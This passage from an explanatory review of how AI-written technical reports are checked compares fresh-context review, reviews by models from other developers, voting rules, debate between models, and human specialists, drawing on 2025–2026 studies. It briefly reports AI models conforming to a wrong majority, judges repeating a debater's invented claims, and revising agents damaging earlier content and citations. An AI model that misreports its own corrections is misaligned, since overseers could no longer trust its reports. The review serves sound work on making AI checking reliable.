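Song's paper also shows that different reviews can find different errors. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the tables. Another concentrated on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. The published first version still credited another paper with figures that don't appear in it. Song found this error only when checking every citation against its source for the revision.

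### Adding a different model

Later in 2026, in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song reviewed the same 30 texts with models from other developers. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors in its first run, and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 (42.7%).

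The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. On the 29 texts with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, did no better than a review by Claude Opus 4.6. A different model is therefore worth adding only if it is good at the task.

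The models also had different strengths. Every reviewer from another developer scored higher on the tutorials than any review by Claude Opus 4.6, while a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on code. Each comparison covers ten texts, and Song didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Another developer's model can also bring its own false beliefs. Song's software attributed 9.4% of the wrong flags to such beliefs. In most of these cases, the checker rejected a real product feature as non-existent, the same mistake Soldani found in an automated summary. A checker may never have encountered a recent feature, so anyone reviewing such a flag should check the current release before deleting the claim.

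### Repeating the check

Checking again usually catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. Song tested this on the same texts in *More Rounds, More Noise* in March 2026. After one fresh review, a second reviewer received either the first reviewer's questions, those questions with answers from a model playing the author, or only the text.

| Review | Planted errors found, of 5 | Other findings | Repeated findings | F1 |
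|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Second fresh review | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

*Averages per text, with the findings of both rounds combined*

With questions and answers, the catch rate rose by about 8 percentage points, but the number of other findings rose by 62%. The second round added about nine such findings for each new planted error it caught. Some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the text, and an instruction against this only partly solved the problem.

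Song concludes that one round is best, but that depends on how serious a missed error would be. Someone checking a safety manual might reasonably accept several wrong flags to find one more error. The scoring also counts repeated findings against a reviewer, although software could merge them. With repeats excluded, the share of correct findings falls from 34% to 26%, a smaller drop than in the published precision. Some of the "other findings" may be real defects that Song hadn't planted.

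The absolute catch rates are less informative. A single fresh review found 53% of the planted errors in this study but 27% in *Cross-Context Review*, mainly because Song had improved the software that matches findings to errors.

How someone combines several passes matters as much as how many there are. Suppose each pass has a 40% chance of noticing a particular error and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a particular true claim. If five passes were independent, three simple rules would give these results:

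| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one pass | 40% | 5% |
| Flag the claim if any of five passes does | 92% | 23% |
| Flag the claim if at least three of five do | 32% | 0.1% |

A majority vote discards errors found in only one or two passes, so here it catches fewer errors than a single pass would. Passes by the same model aren't independent, so repeating them would help less than the table suggests.

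Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that rejecting a proof if any one of several checks flagged an error worked well, while majority voting barely helped. Their best method checks the whole proof first, then checks it more closely in smaller parts. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, it raised GPT-5-mini's catch rate from about 66% (calculated from the published scores) to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

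Many of those apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. When the researchers examined 20 by GPT-5, they found nine serious errors that the human graders had missed, nine minor errors and two unfounded objections. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded. Keeping every flag is therefore much more practical with a strong model. Even then, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes, each extra pass under this rule can only add flags, so precision tends to fall.

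Song's study, *More Rounds, More Noise*, supports voting instead. Its best result, an F1 of 0.393, came from keeping only findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews. The two results are compatible, because removing false alarms raises F1 and many of the errors in Song's texts were easy enough for two reviews to find. Voting makes sense if the work of reviewing extra flags is a bigger problem than missing an error. Otherwise, it is better to keep every flag.

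### Refute-or-Promote

One security project combined all four choices and added a test of the software itself. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and technical standards, published in April 2026. Several AI agents first searched different parts of each target. Every finding then had to survive four stages:

- In stage A, one agent argued that the finding was real and two tried to refute it without seeing the first agent's reasoning.
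- In stage B, two agents argued for the finding and three against it. Some received a full summary, while others saw little more than the claim, so that the earlier discussion couldn't influence them all in the same way.
- In stage C, agents tested the finding by running the software where possible. Other agents reassessed how serious it was and lowered the rating in eight of nine measured cases.
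- In stage D, a model from another developer reviewed a short description of the finding independently.

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidate security findings (79%), and 25 of 30 (83%) in the two campaigns that used the settled procedure. A person chose the targets, reviewed the final reports and could overrule the agents.

The remaining 36 or so security findings aren't the same as the "36+" results in the paper's main table. More than 20 of those results are defects in written standards, which Agarwal counted separately from the 171 candidates. The table lists only about 13 security results: four registered vulnerabilities, eight accepted fixes and at least one compliance issue. A checker that assumed both numbers counted the same findings could wrongly conclude that outsiders had confirmed every surviving security finding.

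Review by another model family also helped with repairs. In one campaign, it found problems in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the original family had approved, as well as three bugs they had missed. But the sample is small, and Agarwal didn't compare the other family's review with an additional review by an equally strong model from the original family.

The most serious failure occurred in an early campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one using a stronger model, all agreed that the library had a security flaw that didn't exist. They had made the same mistaken assumption about how the software behaves. Another agent, working in a fresh context, then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed the flaw wasn't there. Agarwal made testing a required stage because of this case.

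The paper's introduction attributes the endorsement of the flaw to "80+ agents," but its detailed account attributes it to ten reviewers in a campaign that used more than 80 agents. A report stating that over 80 agents endorsed the flaw would therefore match the introduction but contradict the detailed account. A checker that retrieves only the most similar passage would probably stop at the introduction, while a checker looking for a conflicting number has a reason to keep reading. The detailed account is the better basis for a claim because it explains what the agents did.

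Agarwal also cites Song's original finding that a fresh review is better than one in the same session (p = 0.008). Song has since narrowed that finding, so the citation matches the first version of Song's paper but not the current one.

Adversarial review can also reject a true finding. In another campaign, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought nobody could plausibly trigger it. After human intervention, an agent assigned to find a way to trigger it later succeeded, and the flaw became one of the four registered vulnerabilities. This is a reason to have someone argue for a claim before discarding it.

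Agarwal ran the project alone, already had expertise in the field, and changed the procedure along the way. Agarwal didn't run an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect), so the separate effects of refutation, fresh contexts, different models and testing are unknown. Agarwal also didn't measure recall. A rejection rate of 79% could come from a good filter or an overly strict one, and the recovered flaw shows that at least one rejection was wrong.

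Tests also need checking, especially when they give the expected answer. In one campaign, a test program appeared to confirm a flaw in a library, but the result came from the program's own calculation rather than the library's behaviour.

### Letting checkers debate

When checkers discuss a disputed claim until they agree, a wrong majority can persuade those who were right. Hu studied this in *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026), using small open models that answered multiple-choice questions. In one example, a model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in someone's hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the opposite answer after learning that three other models had chosen it.

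A system could prevent such harmful changes only if it could identify when the original answer was right, and then it wouldn't need the discussion. Hu tested whether signals such as models' confidence and internal activity could distinguish right original answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89.

Groups of models that began mostly right usually stayed right, while those that began mostly wrong tended to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups reached the correct consensus at most 32% of the time when they started mostly wrong and at least 71% of the time when they started mostly right. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models made no difference. Mixed groups scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%.

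In Hu's basic test, models saw how the others had voted but not their evidence or arguments, so the results are stronger evidence about conformity than about a debate in which checkers quote sources. Hu found it more useful to add information before models revised their answers, or to avoid showing them a unanimous panel. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a divided one.

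Arguments can mislead a judge too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges often repeated a debater's claim as if they had verified it. In two pairings of models, this kind of shortcut accounted for 92% to 100% of the wrong answers that judges accepted on programming problems. A judge that doesn't run a program can be convinced by an invented account of what it does.

The best evidence for opposing teams comes from *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system called CARP on almost 7,000 claims about facts in Wikipedia. One team looks for evidence that a claim is true and another for evidence that it is false. Each reviews the other's case and may change its position, and a separate moderator decides.

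Removing the opposing teams lowered F1 modestly on all four sets of claims, by 1.45 to 3.15 points. The opposition itself may not have caused the difference, because the version without teams also lost the extra reviews and the chance to correct its reasoning. The test used two small models from 2024 and facts from Wikipedia, which are easier to look up than most technical claims.

CARP's results also suggest that teams of models need evidence to argue about. When Lo and colleagues made the models answer from memory, a team of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o alone on all four sets. The moderator tended to reject claims when the models disagreed and had no source to settle the disagreement.

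An argument between checkers can help a person decide what to look up in the record, but winning it doesn't verify a technical claim.

### Checking the corrections

An agent that rewrites a report to fix an error can introduce new ones. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, first published January 2026) tested five deep research agents. After each agent wrote a report, the researchers asked it to add or correct something, change the format, or reflect on the report and revise it.

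The agents made more than 90% of the specific changes requested, but they also damaged 16% to 28% of the material they had previously covered, depending on the agent. Material counted as damaged if a required point disappeared or became less complete. Requests to change content did the most damage, but requests to change only the format also caused losses.

When OpenAI's agent, based on o4-mini, revised the content of its reports, the share of cited claims supported by their sources also fell, by 10 to 17 percentage points across three sets of questions. Perplexity's agent often removed every citation when asked only to reflect and revise. Repeated revisions could also undo earlier corrections. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66% of the changes requested so far.

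Chen and colleagues also gave the job to a separate model that was good at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, this reduced the share of material damaged after content requests from 30% to 11%, but citation support fell even further than before. The best models available in December 2026 are newer than those tested and may revise more carefully. The study still shows why an agent's report that it made a correction isn't enough to approve the new version.

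The safest approach is to change only the faulty sentences and use software to list every difference between the versions. A checker then has to examine each changed sentence and anything that depends on it. For instance, if "three retries" becomes "five retries", a later statement that the client makes four attempts in total becomes wrong, but the comparison won't highlight that statement because its text didn't change.

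### A procedure and when to stop

The following procedure suits a technical report with claims important enough to check more than once:

1. Give a strong model the claims and their primary records in a fresh context, without earlier notes or verdicts. Controlled experiments show that earlier work can affect a checker, but they don't establish how much a fresh context improves a first check.
2. Separately, give the important claims to a strong model from another developer. Have it list specific ways in which each claim could be false, then look for evidence of each. Controlled evidence supports writing the list first, but only for checking agents' actions. Song's experiment supports pairing two models, although the benefit may come from the second model's ability.
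3. Merge repeated flags and keep those that only one checker raised. Experiments on mathematical proofs support this when missing an error matters more than the cost of reviewing false alarms.
4. Settle each flag by opening the relevant passage, data or code, or by running the software. The OpenSSL case shows how valuable this can be, but it isn't a controlled comparison.
5. Correct the faulty sentences, then check all changed text and the claims that depend on it in a fresh context. The revision experiments show why this is necessary, though they didn't test this particular remedy.

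A reasonable stopping rule is to set a maximum number of full passes in advance, such as three, and to stop earlier if a full pass finds no new confirmed error that matters, someone has settled every flag, and the corrected text has passed its own check. The rule is based on confirmed errors because a checker asked to find faults may keep raising flags indefinitely. In Song's second rounds with questions and answers, reviewers kept raising objections but found no new planted error in half the texts.

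If the third and last pass still finds important errors, the report should go back to its author for more than small corrections. Any claim that nobody can settle should stay marked as unresolved or be removed. The limit of three passes is a practical judgement that no experiment has tested. Even after a pass that finds no new errors, the number remaining has to be estimated separately.

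## Measuring how many errors a checker misses

If 90% of the claims in a report are true, a checker that approves all of them is right 90% of the time but misses every error. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how a checker treats the true claims, because there are so many more of them.

Agreement between a checker and a person can mislead in the same way. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. They agreed on whether the response's description was faithful in 102 cases, but Cohen's kappa was 0.000. With only three disagreements, kappa can be exactly zero only if one side gave all 105 responses the same label. If the judge did this, it missed every description the raters found unfaithful, despite agreeing with them 97% of the time.

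### Approval bias

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured how often models approve bad work in *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025). They had models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then asked 14 models to judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything.

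Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it rejected 16% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, it would catch 23 of them and wrongly reject about 42 valid pieces. The researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a different task would need its own labels. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback drew no objection from any judge, so no voting rule could have caught it.

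They also developed a correction for estimating how much of a model's output is valid, rather than which parts are. A lenient judge overstates the valid share. The correction estimates each judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate from human labels for some models' output, then uses a regression across all the judges to find the valid share that best fits their verdicts on a new model. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 2.8 points with the minority veto and 17.6 points with the worst single judge. The regression depends on good labels because a lenient judge's verdicts carry little information. For a judge with a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, a change of one point in the share accepted moves the estimate by almost five points.

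All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The bias also depends on the task. The citation judges that Leung and colleagues tested in July 2026 mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected good citations.

### Two checkers and one report

Suppose a report has 200 claims, 20 of them false. Two checkers each wrongly flag 5% of the true claims, but one catches 70% of the false claims and the other 25%.

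| | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 14 | 5 |
| True claims flagged | 9 | 9 |
| All flags | 23 | 14 |
| Claims passed | 177 | 186 |
| False claims among those passed | 6 (3.4%) | 15 (8.1%) |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 88.0% |

The accuracies are only 4.5 points apart, but the weaker checker leaves two and a half times as many errors in the report.

Someone who sees only the flags can't tell which checker they have. The better checker would also raise about 14 flags on a report with only six false claims. About four of those flags would be right, compared with five of the weaker checker's flags on the original report, so reviewing them would hardly help.

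In general, if b is the base rate, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of passed claims that are false is

b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

If only 2% of the report's claims were false, 98.4% of the claims that the weaker checker passed would be true, even though it would have missed three quarters of the errors. The percentage would be high because the report had few errors to begin with.

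### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors in a copy of the report and count how many the checker flags. This also shows which errors each method misses. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted errors in artificial datasets that imitate values extracted from scientific papers. A check based on physical laws was almost never wrong when it flagged a value, but it caught only 33% of the errors because most records lacked the quantities it needed. A model caught 72% but raised more false alarms, and all the methods together caught 81%.

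Easy errors make a checker look better than it is. In the legal test from *Is this Citation on Point?*, models caught nearly every citation that named the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in court opinions. They often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) discarded a first set of errors because models caught them too easily. To make the errors harder to catch, Litvak deleted text from the ten psychology papers as well as changing it, for example by removing a sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main outcome. Of the final 100 errors, the best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One was the authors' statement that they had reported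 all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures.

A checker can catch far more planted errors than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewing system built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. It caught more than 70% of planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, but only 16% to 26% of the errors for which authors had withdrawn their papers, depending on how closely the review had to match the authors' explanation. Part of the gap has other causes, because the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics while the contradictions were planted in AI papers, and some authors' explanations were vague. The planted errors were also easier to notice, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding sentences.

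A tester can plant realistic errors by basing them on the mistakes that people or models make in similar documents. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted 773 faulty claims from coding agents' reasoning. In 53%, the agent misstated what a real piece of code does or has to do, and in 25% it stretched a true statement too far. Only 11% referred to the wrong thing or to something that doesn't exist. A test made up mostly of invented function names would therefore be too easy.

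It helps if the tester knows the subject well. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers that team members had co-written, which let them include mistakes that only a specialist would recognise.

The errors should also vary in severity. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used three levels. For citations, a subtle error slightly changed a quoted value, a clear one credited a source with the wrong method, and a blatant one reversed the source's conclusion. They made three faulty copies of each paper with at most four errors each, because a paper full of mistakes would be unlike a real one. They also had every system review an unaltered copy, which let them count false alarms.

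Someone then has to confirm that each planted error is a real one, because the test counts a miss even when a checker is right to ignore the change. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one model write the errors and another remove changes that were harmless or looked like typing mistakes. The researchers then examined 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous.

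Nguyen and colleagues also warn that models may write the kinds of errors that models can detect. GPT-5 did unusually well on paper-code mismatches it had written itself, which is a reason to take this warning seriously. It is safer to have a person, or at least a different model, plant the errors.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a checker misses. If it flags 14 of 20 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If it also finds 14 real errors in a report, the best estimate is that the report had 20 (14 / 0.7), though any number from 16 to 31 is consistent with the test. Even that range assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

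### Sampling the claims that passed

A person can avoid that assumption by checking a random sample of the claims the checker passed. This takes longer because the person has to go back to the primary record for each one.

If a share p of the passed claims is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no errors in n claims therefore gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence.

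| Claims checked, none wrong | Upper bound on the share wrong | In 186 passed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 28 errors |
| 60 | 5% | 9 errors |
| 100 | 3% | 6 errors |

Finding no false claims in a sample of 20 passed claims is weak evidence that a checker misses few errors. In the example with the weaker checker, where 15 of the 186 passed claims are false, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 17% of the time. A sample of 60 would almost always contain at least one.

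If a person finds errors in a sample of the claims the checker passed, they can estimate its catch rate, the share of all errors it caught. For example, four errors in a sample of 60 suggest about 12 among all 186 passed claims. If the checker's flags led to five confirmed errors, it caught roughly 5 of 17 errors, or 29%.

The sample has to be random, since choosing the claims that look most doubtful would exaggerate the error rate. It also makes sense to check every claim that would do serious harm if false, and count those results separately. The person checking the sample will miss some errors too, and a tester can measure how many by including claims with known answers without identifying them, as DeepFact did with experts.

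### Comparing two passes

Comparing the results of two passes gives an estimate without planting errors or checking a sample. Suppose one pass finds 12 real errors and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The second pass found 8 of the 12 errors from the first, so its catch rate seems to be about two thirds. If its 10 errors are two thirds of the total, there are 15. In general,

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors that the two passes found and m is the number they have in common. Here the passes found 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains.

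Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Researchers who study software inspection have used it to estimate how many defects reviewers missed.

The calculation works only if the errors found by one pass are no easier for the other pass to find than the remaining errors are. Two checkers usually find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. In Song's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of about 102, but there were 150. It therefore implies that both passes missed about 17 errors, when they actually missed 65.

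Adding more checkers doesn't solve this problem. All of Litvak's systems missed the same seven deletions, so comparing their results could not have revealed those errors.

The estimate can also be too high. If one pass looks mainly at references and the other mainly at numbers, they will find few of the same errors, even if each finds nearly everything of its kind. False alarms can also raise the estimate, so a person should confirm the errors before counting them. For two general passes by similar models, though, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, so a low one is only a weak reason to stop checking.

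### A study that checked only the flags

Researchers often measure how many of a checker's flags are right but don't count the errors it misses. In a careful study of this kind from October 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 400 attempts by coding agents, built on four open models, to solve problems in real software. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the agents' reasoning, such as statements about how a function behaves. An agent using the same model then compared each claim with the code, the task description and the documentation of outside libraries. It judged 62,587 claims supported and 8,540 refuted, and left the rest unresolved.

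The researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims and confirmed that 773 of them, or 86.3%, were faulty. From this they estimate that at least 9.6% of all the claims were faulty. They call this a lower bound because they didn't look for faulty claims among those the agent had accepted. They say that checking every claim by hand would have taken too much work.

Checking a random sample of the supported claims would have taken much less work. If they had checked 300, about a third as many as they reviewed in the other group, and found no errors, they could have concluded that at most about 1% of the supported claims were faulty. Each percentage point would add about 626 faulty claims to the total.

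The study also provides some evidence about misses. The researchers read the reasoning behind 188 failed attempts and found 182 faulty claims that had caused defects in the agents' code. The checking agent had refuted 150 of them (82.4%). If it caught the same share of all faulty claims, the true figure would be about 11.7% instead of 9.6%. But the 182 claims aren't a random sample, because the researchers found them by working back from code that had failed its tests. Mistakes with such visible effects may be easier to refute than others.

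They are also the claims that matter most to someone using the code. In the failed attempts, only about one faulty claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect. When the researchers corrected one of the 182 claims, the agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time. A checker could therefore miss many faulty claims and still be useful if it caught most of the harmful ones, which is a reason to measure the catch rate for important claims separately.

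### Finding errors in published papers

Corrections and retractions supply real errors for testing checkers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 papers that the original authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error. A flag had to identify both the right error and its location, and any flag not on the list counted as false. In four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

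Newer systems do much better on proofs. In June 2026, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's tool on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini found 16 (55.2%) in a single reading. The tool, which runs the same model but divides the paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper on Banach spaces, Gemini's single reading missed a false claim that the tool disproved with a counterexample.

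Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to SPOT's 21.1%, but the comparison exaggerates the progress because, as they acknowledge, the older figure includes duplicated images and comes from the stricter scoring. They give no false-alarm figure for this test. When an earlier version of the tool reviewed papers for authors at two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

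Other studies apply a checker to papers whose errors nobody has listed. Bianchi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published AI papers in December 2025, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. People confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they reviewed (83%), though most of the mistakes were minor. The checker caught 60% of the 90 errors the team had planted. If both rates held for all the papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6). The estimate is rough, partly because people reviewed flags only from papers in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake.

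| Study | Errors | Best system | Caught | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 real, ten fields | o3 | 21% | 94% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | 90 planted, AI | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 17% |
| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 real, proofs and equations | Google's tool | 90% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Planted, eight subjects | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | – |
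| Teo and colleagues, October 2026 | Real, withdrawn papers | Their system with Claude Sonnet 4 | 16–26% | – |
| Litvak, November 2026 | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 13% |

*A dash means that the study gives no figure for this test. Bianchi and colleagues and Zubeldia and colleagues measured false flags on papers without planted errors.*

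None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, which probably catch more errors. The last column is also missing some figures. GPT-5.5, for example, caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments in total, and nobody checked how many of the rest were right.

The share of errors a model catches can vary widely with its instructions and with what it opens. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, on astrophysics papers in two tests with the same tools. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it ran no calculations and caught 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and caught 61.0%.

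Even then, it never opened a cited paper, although it could have, and it caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to read the cited papers, and it caught 46.7%. Requiring this gave no clear advantage on machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew much of that literature. A catch rate measured on famous papers may therefore be higher than the rate for a report that cites obscure ones.

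## What human reviewers add

Most of the procedures described so far end with a person who confirms a flag, settles a disagreement or supplies the correct answer for a test. People miss errors too, even in subjects they know well.

### Specialists in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, first released in March 2026, Huang and colleagues had doctoral students check AI-written reports on subjects the students had published on. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep research systems answered them. The student then picked the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking, and judged about 40 claims per report.

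The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the others. The specialists knew about the hidden test, and their full pay depended on passing it, but they judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly.

To make the false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, copying the kinds of mistakes they had seen models make. One altered sentence swapped the findings of two papers. Another changed the frequency of a resistance gene from one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third changed "among the factors" to "the primary factor". For the true claims, they chose narrow, cited statements, and a model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each one. When the specialists later saw how the researchers had built the hidden claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

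The design called for four false claims for every true one, and the final set has 120 false and 23 true. Someone who always answered "false" would have scored 84%, but the specialists didn't know the proportions, so it would be unfair to call them worse than a guess. They got 56 claims wrong, and at most 23 of those can have been true, so most of their mistakes were false claims they accepted. They accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120, which means they caught between 53% and 73%.

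A difficult claim could take hours to check, and in a pilot study reviewers' attention faded as the sessions went on. Even a small change of subject made reviewers slower and less accurate, as when someone who worked on training language models checked a report about how models retrieve documents. Adding a second specialist often didn't help, because people from a neighbouring field tended to defer to the first.

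### Judging disputes

Three more rounds followed, each with an AI agent that had checked the same claims. Where the agent's verdict differed from the current one, the specialist compared the evidence for both and decided which to keep. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at judging disputes than at checking claims unaided. But two other things changed along with the experts' role, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The agents got stronger, going from a general-purpose agent running GPT-4.1 to the researchers' own checker running GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. The experts also reviewed the same claims several times. No comparison group rechecked the claims alone or worked with the same agent throughout.

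The first round of disputes is the most informative, because the published percentages can be converted into counts.

| | Specialist right at first | Specialist wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 64 (all stayed right) | 40 (32 corrected) |
| Agent wrong | 23 (19 stayed right) | 16 (none corrected) |

The specialists alone were right on 87 claims and the agent on 104. Together they were right on 115, which is 11 more than if the specialists had accepted everything the agent proposed. In the 23 cases where the specialists had been right and the agent wrong, they adopted its mistake only 4 times. But even if the specialists had settled every disagreement correctly, they would have reached only 127 correct verdicts, or 89%, because both they and the agent were wrong about the other 16 claims. It took a later agent, which found different evidence, to correct those.

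Huang and colleagues also tested AI agents as auditors. Each of the three agents checked the claims alone, then chose between its own verdict and another agent's. In every pairing, the verdicts chosen this way were more accurate than those the audited agent had reached alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the agents were limited more by the evidence they had found than by their skill in judging it. The researchers plan to let agents handle most future updates to their benchmark and to have experts audit it again once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

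The researchers then compared their checker with earlier ones on the 621 claims in the final test set, including the hidden claims. Among the earlier checkers, FIRE, SAFE and VeriScore break a sentence into small facts and look for each in search results. GPT-Researcher is a deep research agent they adapted for checking.

| Checker | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact's checker, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% |
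| DeepFact's checker, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 76% | 12% |
| The same, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% |
| FIRE, GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 59% | 42% |
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% |
| VeriScore, GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 77% | 63% |

*Catch rates are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. They count unsupported claims as false.*

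In the version published at ACL in July 2026, Huang and colleagues report that their checker was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier research agent and 24.9 points more accurate than the best traditional fact-checker. The earlier systems failed in different ways, which the accuracy figures don't show. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim, while SAFE caught as many unsupported claims as the best checker but also rejected most of the supported ones. Checking ten claims at a time cut the cost from $1.16 to $0.21 per claim. The share of unsupported claims it caught also fell by about 20 percentage points, though Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor.

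The comparison probably favours DeepFact's checker somewhat, because the specialists settled many of the labels by judging disputes with that same checker. The answers to the hidden claims don't have this problem.

### How researchers check answers

Most checking of AI answers happens outside test conditions. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 researchers (11 doctoral students and 5 postdocs). Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned to do with a language model. They didn't know the study was about verification. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

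Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust language models. Six nevertheless put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis, and six noticed inaccuracies but accepted them as unimportant. Whether people checked depended heavily on what they already knew. They noticed when a summary of a familiar paper seemed wrong and went back to the original, but they often accepted summaries of papers they had never read, where they were less able to recognise mistakes.

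A successful check could also lead participants to stop too early. One participant confirmed a single quotation, concluded that the model was quoting correctly, and did not check the next two.

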